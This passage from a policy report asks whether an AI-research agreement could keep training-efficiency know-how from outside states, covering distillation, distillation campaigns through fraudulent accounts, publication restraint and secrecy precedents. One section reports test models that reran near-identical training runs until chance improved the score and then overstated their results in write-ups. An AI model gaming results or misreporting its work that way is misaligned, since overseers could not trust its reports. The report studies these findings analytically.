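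Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. It has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 well before the announcement, so its real lead was longer than these intervals suggest. This is some evidence that secrecy can prolong a lead, but only secrecy about the product's existence.

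Epoch AI gives several reasons why imitation probably does not make up for a tenfold gap:

- An imitator that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in the meantime.
- MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying settled most questions.
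- The leaders copy too. They read the academic literature, and they can study open models as easily as anyone.

Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. I give this estimate little weight because market value is a very poor measure of compute saved, and Epoch AI warns that the two are not directly comparable.

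### What open-weight models disclose

Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture, and MLA is part of the architecture of DeepSeek's models, so anyone who downloaded one would find MLA even if DeepSeek had never described it. GRPO, however, is a training method that leaves no recognisable part in the finished model. Outsiders know about it because DeepSeek chose to publish it.

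The same limit applies to the strongest Chinese open models of 2026. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* takes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), as the level to match. Outsiders can learn from the weights of such models how the model handles attention, how large its parts are and how it stores its numbers, but the weights do not contain the training data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed. Lambert, who trains open models, describes the missing part as a long and strenuous process in which the developer, after a first round of training on example answers, has to generate and filter more examples and then carry out extensive reinforcement learning.

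The broad outline of that work is often public. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most frontier laboratories converged in 2026 on training several specialist models and then distilling them into one, because it is hard to make a single model good at everything through reinforcement learning. An outside state can learn this from a blog post, but it would still have to make the method work.

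Developers may stop releasing strong open models. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and releases the others, and Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Meta was retreating from its earlier commitment to openness. An agreement could stop its parties from releasing more, but nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of hard drives, so every outside state would still have today's models to study and modify.

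### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek ran the clearest public experiment. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and trained smaller models on them. Epoch AI reports the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on three tests: AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

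| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, a model would need several times more pre-training compute to reach these scores on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. Because the two estimates are so far apart, Epoch AI trusts neither as a measure of general ability.

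Broader comparisons suggest that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first comparison counts data and the second counts parameters, and Epoch AI admits that neither converts neatly into compute.

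According to Hugging Face, the student models in the R1 experiment trained only on text that R1 had written, and text is what paying users of a model receive. Epoch AI believed the experiment used a form of distillation in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which companies do not give to paying users. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could do than Epoch AI supposed. However, R1 shows its full reasoning, while leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and that Chinese developers have had to extract the reasoning by getting around the intended use of the service.

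Epoch AI adds four caveats. First, capabilities become harder to transfer as the student model gets smaller, as the last rows of the table show. Epoch AI thinks a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad abilities. Second, distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted but worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. Third, the leaders could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Fourth, distillation does not replace reinforcement learning.

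*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier Interconnects piece by Lambert, explains that last caveat. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A developer can distil a good starting point, but it still needs chips for reinforcement learning, which has become a larger share of training.

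### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

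Interconnects estimated that the exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, with nearly all of them from MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens, so this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make little difference.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The agencies named six companies, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Later that month, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as groundless, and a spokesperson called distillation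 a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

There seems to be good evidence that distillation took place on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it is the core of Chinese progress. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 was released in January 2025. The advisory also states that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect on that model.

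Chinese documents confirm that developers and researchers there train models on the outputs of US models, a practice called distillation, but don't establish how much it matters. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it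 is one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Other observers agree with those two. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect of distillation oversold and expects that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively if it stopped. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies that have come to rely on distillation. No published measurement settles the question. I think distillation saves time when a developer enters an area where it is behind, but explains less of the progress of companies that already have strong training programmes. An outside state without such a programme would depend on distillation more.

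Anthropic and the US agencies recommend countering distillation by detecting suspicious patterns of use, sharing intelligence between companies, and making answers less useful for training when a company suspects it is happening. Interconnects considers it almost impossible to block distillation fully while anyone can buy access, and much harder than restricting chip shipments. Governments bound by an agreement could forbid general sale of the most capable models. Companies competing for customers will not stop selling them on their own, since they would lose a great deal of revenue.

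Outside states could also train their models on the output of open-weight models, which require no account that anyone could block. American developers already do this. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, began fine-tuning its own model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The teacher model doesn't have to be the strongest available. Lambert notes that builders of open reasoning models have often found a smaller and less obvious model to be the best teacher.

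### Whether this closes a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference. It expects imitation to help both sides and invention to favour the leaders, if it favours either side. It expects distillation to shrink the gap severalfold, but not tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is limited and that the outcome could be different, especially after another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. A developer that wants only a narrow set of abilities can save much more compute.

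This is good news for the parties if they are in a race, but it may not hold under an agreement. Epoch AI considers who can keep up with a moving frontier, whereas under a research ban the frontier stands still and an outside state only has to reach a fixed level of capability. It no longer matters that the parties benefit from the same methods, or that they would have moved ahead during a three-month training run. Suppose an outside state has a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous model, and distillation saves it a factor of four. It is then short by a factor of 2.5, which is less than a year of progress at the usual threefold rate. A state working alone would take longer to close that gap, but the gap would not grow in the meantime.

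An outside state may also want only a narrow capability. If the parties fear help with weapons or cyberattacks more than general ability, they have reason to worry about the larger savings that Epoch AI found on single benchmarks.

However, if the United States and China both join, the remaining states may have a hundredth or less of the leaders' compute, and cutting their compute needs severalfold would still leave them far behind. Also, the companies in Epoch AI's comparison could buy access to the newest American models, and an agreement could stop such sales.

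### Whether AI systems can rediscover withheld methods

All of this assumes that people do the searching. If AI systems could do it, an outside state would need neither a leak nor many skilled researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

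Neither model came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains from methods the rules didn't allow, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. A state relying on such models would need experts to check everything the models reported.

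In the follow-up tests, two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the technique and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result either, even when given the text of the paper. These results suggest that a leaked document may be less useful than one would fear, at least to a state without engineers who can fill in what it omits.

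The test covered one technique and a handful of models. Owen and Bye call the results early and add that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reach a similar judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The results therefore apply to autumn 2026, not to the later years of an agreement.

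Training methods may be among the harder things for AI systems to rediscover. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents have made progress only on narrow tests where success is easy to verify. Training methods can be judged only through experiments, which use compute and give noisy results. A major AI power outside the agreement could pay for many such experiments and use its own strong models to run them. The parties should therefore expect secrecy to work less well against it than against a state with few chips and last year's open-weight models.

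### Which know-how stays secret longest

Two concepts from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues help to classify insights. An insight's observability is how far outsiders can detect it from a system's behaviour or other external signs. Its shelf life is how long it remains valuable to the holder, which depends on when something better replaces it and when somebody else finds it. They suggest that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

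Outsiders learn soonest about ideas that customers can see. The RAND study cites the concept of a reasoning model as something easy to notice, and rivals to o1 appeared within months. Architectural designs are the next to become known. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can hide much of the design, although outsiders may infer some of it from the model's speed, outputs and benchmark results. If the company releases the weights, the design becomes public.

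Subtle improvements to training stay secret longer. A method of filtering data, a schedule that keeps a large run stable, or a reinforcement-learning technique like GRPO may leave no trace that an outsider could recognise. The same is true of knowledge about which promising ideas failed, which saves a laboratory the compute needed to try them. Techniques that show their value only at large scale should also stay secret, at least from a state with few chips.

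Most of these details bring only small gains, though, and an outside state does not need the same ones. It can reach the same efficiency through a different set of small improvements, or distil a finished model that already benefits from the parties' improvements. The parties can expect to protect a large collection of details for longer than any single one. Protection would last longest under a research ban, because fewer people would be looking for replacements.

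## Publication restraint by laboratories and scientists

The parties can keep a training method secret only while everyone who knows it declines to publish it. Publication restraint means withholding, delaying or trimming research results, by choice or under an agreed norm. The leading AI companies already practise it for commercial reasons. But machine learning has been an unusually open field, and most of its papers come from people outside those companies.

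### How machine-learning results circulate

The most important machine-learning papers usually appear at peer-reviewed conferences. Review takes months, so authors tend to post a preprint (an unreviewed version) on arXiv, a free public server, as soon as the paper is ready, which also establishes that they had the result first. Many release their code too. In an interview for *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that others often build on a result before anyone has reviewed it. Companies that announce a new model often write a technical report or blog post instead, and choose how much detail to include.

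Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, said in the same interview that China would still have access to American results if joint research with Chinese laboratories ended, because any researcher with basic coding skills, computing power and data can download a paper and reproduce its result. Some American officials hoped that ending joint research would cut off that access.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. They include roughly 124,000 journal articles, 62,000 conference papers and a similar number of preprints. Universities produced 68% of the total and companies 11.5%. Only a small part of this literature can have much effect on how much compute general-purpose models need, but someone would have to identify that part before publication in order to withhold it.

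China accounted for 17.8% of the publications, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. The database gives no country for another 39%. If those papers are distributed like the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. Of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. An agreement that included both countries could therefore reach the researchers behind most of the influential work, but one without China would miss a large part of it.

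### What companies already withhold

Companies used to accept open publication because it built their reputation and helped them hire, and because few of the results were worth much money. Pouget expected them to become more secretive once products like ChatGPT showed that the newest research could make money. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already complained to *TIME* about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the literature without contributing to it. In February 2024 Semafor reported that the top AI companies were asking employees to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

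Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025 seven of its current and former scientists described its new publication rules to the *Financial Times*. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the report. DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers altogether.

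The decline in open publication had not reversed by 2026. In June The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish more open research because the frontier companies were publishing less. In August Fortune (2026) covered an analysis by Zeki, a firm that tracks scientific talent, which found that of the staff who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists, though the only evidence is that the departures coincided with the rules. If they are right, delaying papers by six months to keep them from rivals may also lead researchers to join those rivals.

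Broader statistics point the same way:

- Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and released it as open source for only 4.
- Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024.
- The share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), although other researchers engage with those papers more than before.

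*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline at five AI conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The company papers that remain document their methods better than earlier ones did. One explanation the paper offers is that companies now release code and data when these no longer give them an edge. If so, outside states would learn less from these papers than the better documentation suggests.

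Start-ups publish even less. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues searched for papers led by staff of 317 AI companies that had reached a value of over $1 billion. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported that more than half of the companies had none, and that together they produced about 0.1% of AI papers in 2025. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, so it somewhat overstates the secrecy. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, explained that a drug company can patent what it publishes, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure.

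None of these figures covers only efficiency know-how, but companies have a particularly strong reason to withhold it. A method that cuts compute needs by a fifth would save $2 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute.

The parties to an agreement would benefit from companies' secrecy about their methods without having to pay for it, but they could not depend on it. A company withholds a method only for as long as doing so serves its own interests. It may publish once a competitor has caught up, or to attract recruits, whether or not a state outside the agreement could use the method.

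### What a norm of restraint would need

To turn this habit into a norm that serves an agreement, the parties would first have to define sensitive work clearly enough for authors to recognise it before posting a paper. A numerical rule might cover any method that at least halves the compute needed for a given performance. Like the MIRI draft's ban on dramatic savings, this rule would allow many small gains that multiply into a large one. A lower threshold would cover much ordinary engineering. Authors with small budgets also cannot measure what a method would save at large scale. The parties would probably have to list subjects instead, such as low-precision training or reinforcement learning for reasoning, and accept that the list would cover much harmless work.

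Conference reviewers usually see a paper too late to restrict it, because the preprint is already online. Review under a publication norm would therefore have to take place at the author's university or company, at the preprint server, or at a body set up by the parties to the agreement. If one paper in a hundred fell under the norm, reviewers would receive about 2,600 a year, or ten each working day. A specialist staff could manage that if authors or software reliably identified which papers to send them. Leaving the review to companies creates a conflict of interest. Former DeepMind researchers said that the company was reluctant to release papers that showed its Gemini models in a poor light, and any company could use a security norm to justify withholding such results.

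The reviewer can delay a paper or remove parts of it. A six-month delay, like any six-month lag, gives an advantage equivalent to at most a 1.7-fold difference in compute, and only if nobody else finds the method in the meantime. Publishing the result without the method preserves the author's credit but reveals that the result is achievable. The RoseTTAFold team needed little more than that knowledge to imitate AlphaFold 2. Withholding the result too would protect the method better but leave the author with nothing to show an employer.

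The norm also needs a way for approved readers to get the full text. Otherwise the parties' own laboratories would repeat one another's work, and nobody could check it. The parties would have to agree on who qualifies, and each new reader could pass the method on.

Finally, restraint works only if nearly everyone able to publish complies. If ten laboratories independently find the same technique and each has a 95% chance of keeping it quiet, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 36%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Even well-meaning laboratories will judge the danger differently, and the one that thinks it smallest is the most likely to publish.

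### Fission research, 1939–1942

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction was possible if each fission released enough neutrons to cause further ones. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their measurements of how many neutrons were released. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not, and published in March that fission releases neutrons. The Americans then released their own results. The Paris group had ended Szilard's attempt after roughly two months. In April it estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, and within days German scientists were writing to their government about the uses of uranium.

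A second attempt, in 1940, was much more successful. The war had begun, and most of the relevant physicists outside Germany and the Soviet Union were in countries that wanted Germany to lose. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still prove priority. The paper that announced plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941 but was not published until 1946.

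The restraint may have hindered the German nuclear project. At Szilard's urging, Fermi's group withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. In 1941 German scientists measured impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since the German army also considered pure graphite too expensive.

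The halt in publication also helped reveal the American bomb project. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look for responses to a discovery about fission that he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. From this alone he correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had reported on the British project in 1941, so Flerov's letter was at most one of the reasons the Soviet Union resumed its uranium research later in 1942.

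### Cryptography in the 1980s

Encryption was almost entirely a government subject until academics began to publish on it in the 1970s. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society that such papers might violate export law. MIT briefly stopped mailing the paper on RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse.

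Some authors took part in the scheme, and the NSA seems to have objected to few of their papers. The scheme did little to slow public cryptography, which was growing in several countries and which banks and computer companies wanted.

In 1989 the NSA did object to a paper that Xerox had submitted, by its researcher Ralph Merkle, on two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company, a large government contractor, complied. But a reviewer had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on an internet discussion group. One reader was enough to defeat the request, even though Merkle and Xerox had gone along with it.

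### The H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December a biosecurity board that advises the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

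Officials never set up that channel. They could not settle who should qualify or how to stop recipients from sharing the text, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in full in May and *Science* the second in June, about five or six months after the board's request. Influenza researchers also paused such experiments for about a year.

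Conditions for restraint were better for the H5N1 bird flu papers than they would be for machine learning. There were two papers, two journals and one reviewing board, and everyone involved accepted that a pandemic would be terrible. But Fouchier had described the main result at a conference in Malta before the board asked for details to be withheld.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It also withheld the training data and training code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it gave a few research groups access under agreements and looked for signs of misuse, but found no strong evidence of any.

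By August two researchers from Brown University had trained and released a model the same size as GPT-2. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's paper had described GPT-2's design and how the company collected its training text, so outsiders already knew most of the method. The case is therefore better evidence about withholding a finished model than about withholding a method. It shows how short the delay can be when one company acts alone and imitation is cheap. A comparable imitation of a frontier model would now cost far more, which helps the parties against states with few chips.

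### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help users develop such attacks.

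Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the findings had prompted a warning the NSA issued three days earlier. The statement followed what Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described in *The world is not ending* as a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

The companies publish some results of this kind. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and described both in a public post. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies seem to treat an attack as sensitive if it threatens a widely used system. Because this is a yes-or-no test, it is much easier to state than a definition of sensitive efficiency know-how.

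The announcement inevitably helps anyone who wants to find the same weaknesses, because it reveals that they exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer post-quantum standards do not share them. Exact dates might also have shown how hard the search was, which is presumably one reason the companies withheld them. The companies could hardly have said nothing, because they wanted everyone to switch to the newer standards. Two laboratories had already made such discoveries separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs."

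The cryptographic methods need to stay secret only until users have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. Secrecy about an efficiency method has no such end date, because nothing the parties do to their own systems makes the method less useful to an outside state. But nobody needs a public warning about a better training method, so a company could conceal even the fact that the method exists. It is too early to know whether the cryptographic methods will stay secret.

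### What restraint could add to an agreement

Restraint is attractive mainly because the parties could start it almost at once, without a treaty body or new law. Breit's committee began work within months, and DeepMind introduced its embargo by changing its internal rules. Running such a system mostly takes reviewers' time. Authors lose credit while they wait to publish, but the parties could keep a sealed register of dated manuscripts, as the wartime journals did.

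Flerov's inference may be harder to repeat in machine learning. He noticed that researchers who had been publishing freely on one subject had suddenly stopped. AI companies already withhold many results for commercial reasons, so an outside state would learn little if one more paper went unpublished. Universities have no such commercial explanation for silence, so if every academic working on low-precision training stopped publishing in the same month, foreign researchers would notice and know which subject to investigate.

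Defectors are a more serious problem, and China is the most important source of them if it stays outside the agreement. No American norm could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing GRPO. But Chinese openness has limits. Stanford University (2025) rated DeepSeek, like Meta, as quite opaque despite its open models. Chinese companies may be publishing to gain reputation and staff, as American ones once did, and if they took the lead they could stop for the same reasons American companies did.

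With both countries in the agreement, restraint looks more promising, at least for methods that only a few companies can discover because testing them takes very large training runs. Those companies already want to keep such methods secret, and a government could talk to all of them in a week. Restraint looks much less promising for ideas that a graduate student can test on a handful of chips. Thousands of people might find one, many of them in countries that never joined. Under a voluntary norm, an author who disagrees with the reviewer can also still post the paper.

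## Classification and export control of technical knowledge

Classification and export control laws can punish an author who publishes a restricted paper. Classification limits who may know a piece of information, and it excludes most citizens of the state that imposes it as well as foreigners. Under export control, a company's engineers may know a controlled method and discuss it with fellow citizens, but they need a licence to send it abroad or, under American law, to teach it to some foreign colleagues. Classification is therefore the stronger barrier, but it also cuts off scientists in the parties' own countries.

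### Secret from birth

In the United States, information usually becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not cover a training method that a company invents with its own money.

Unlike other technical information, nuclear weapons information in the United States is classified from the moment it is created, without any official's decision. Lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which since a 1954 revision has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. A new weapon design that a physicist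 works out at home from textbooks is therefore secret even if no official has seen it. Passing on such information is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a lesser crime if the person only has reason to believe that it will do so.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats this rule as the most readily available precedent for classifying AI research, partly because it covers private and academic work. An AI version would need a definition about as clear as "design of atomic weapons". A definition that covered every way to save compute would include much ordinary engineering, as a broad publication norm would. The paper also concedes that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building a bomb, so control would have to rely more on secrecy. This difference matters less for a state with very few chips, whose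 position is somewhat like that of a state without plutonium.

### Britain after 1946

The 1946 Act is a test of how a legal cut-off affects a capable outsider, because it shut out Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain had joined its project to the American one under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 and had sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed and assembled. The Act ended most of this exchange. Many members of Congress who voted for it did not know what wartime leaders had promised Britain.

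In January 1947, five months after the Act became law, British ministers decided to build their own bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and the returning scientists wrote down what they remembered. They knew much less about producing plutonium, which the Americans had done at a separate site that the British had hardly seen, so Britain had to work out much of the reactor and chemical engineering for itself. Its first large reactor, at Windscale, started up in October 1950. The first British bomb, close in design to the Nagasaki bomb, exploded off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

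Britain needed about six years from the cut-off, while the Manhattan Project had needed about three, with British help and far more money. Nobody can say how much of the six years was due to secrecy. Britain tested its bomb within months of producing its first usable plutonium, which suggests that the timing depended on the factories and that the missing know-how mattered mainly where it would have helped Britain build them faster. An outside state whose engineers had once worked in the parties' AI laboratories would start from a similar position, because they would remember the main ideas but have to work out the details again.

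After Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the United States and Britain resumed exchanging weapons information in 1958. By then Britain had repeated much of the American work that US law had kept secret from it.

### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has ruled directly on whether the born-secret rule can stop a publication. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to block publication, and in March the judge did, reasoning that free speech could not extend to information destructive enough to end free speech.

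The order lasted about six months. In May, an investigator for the defense found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that described much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court reviewed the decision, so it does not bind other courts.

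The injunction restrained one magazine, but Morland's public sources remained available to everyone. By going to court, the government also signaled to foreign weapons designers that the article was worth reading. Mark and Scher note that a criminal trial may also force the government to confirm or reveal further secrets, so officials often prefer to punish leakers through internal procedures. A state that prosecuted a researcher for publishing a training method would probably have to prove in court that the method works.

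### Patent secrecy and university research

The US government can also impose secrecy on individual inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made permanent a wartime power that Congress first granted in 1917. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

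In 1978 the office issued one such order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. It lifted the order within about two months, after the university protested.

Secrecy orders would restrict little efficiency know-how because they apply only to inventions in patent applications. A company can keep a training method as a trade secret, and an academic can post one online, without applying for a patent.

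For universities, the main American policy is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985 after a dispute over Soviet access to American science. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego, some of them days before their authors were to speak. A National Academy of Sciences panel then concluded that open university research had contributed little to Soviet military gains, and recommended strict secrecy in a few narrow areas.

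NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research of this kind, the government should classify it. Otherwise, the government may restrict how scientists conduct or report the work only where a statute allows it. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy, including after the September 2001 attacks.

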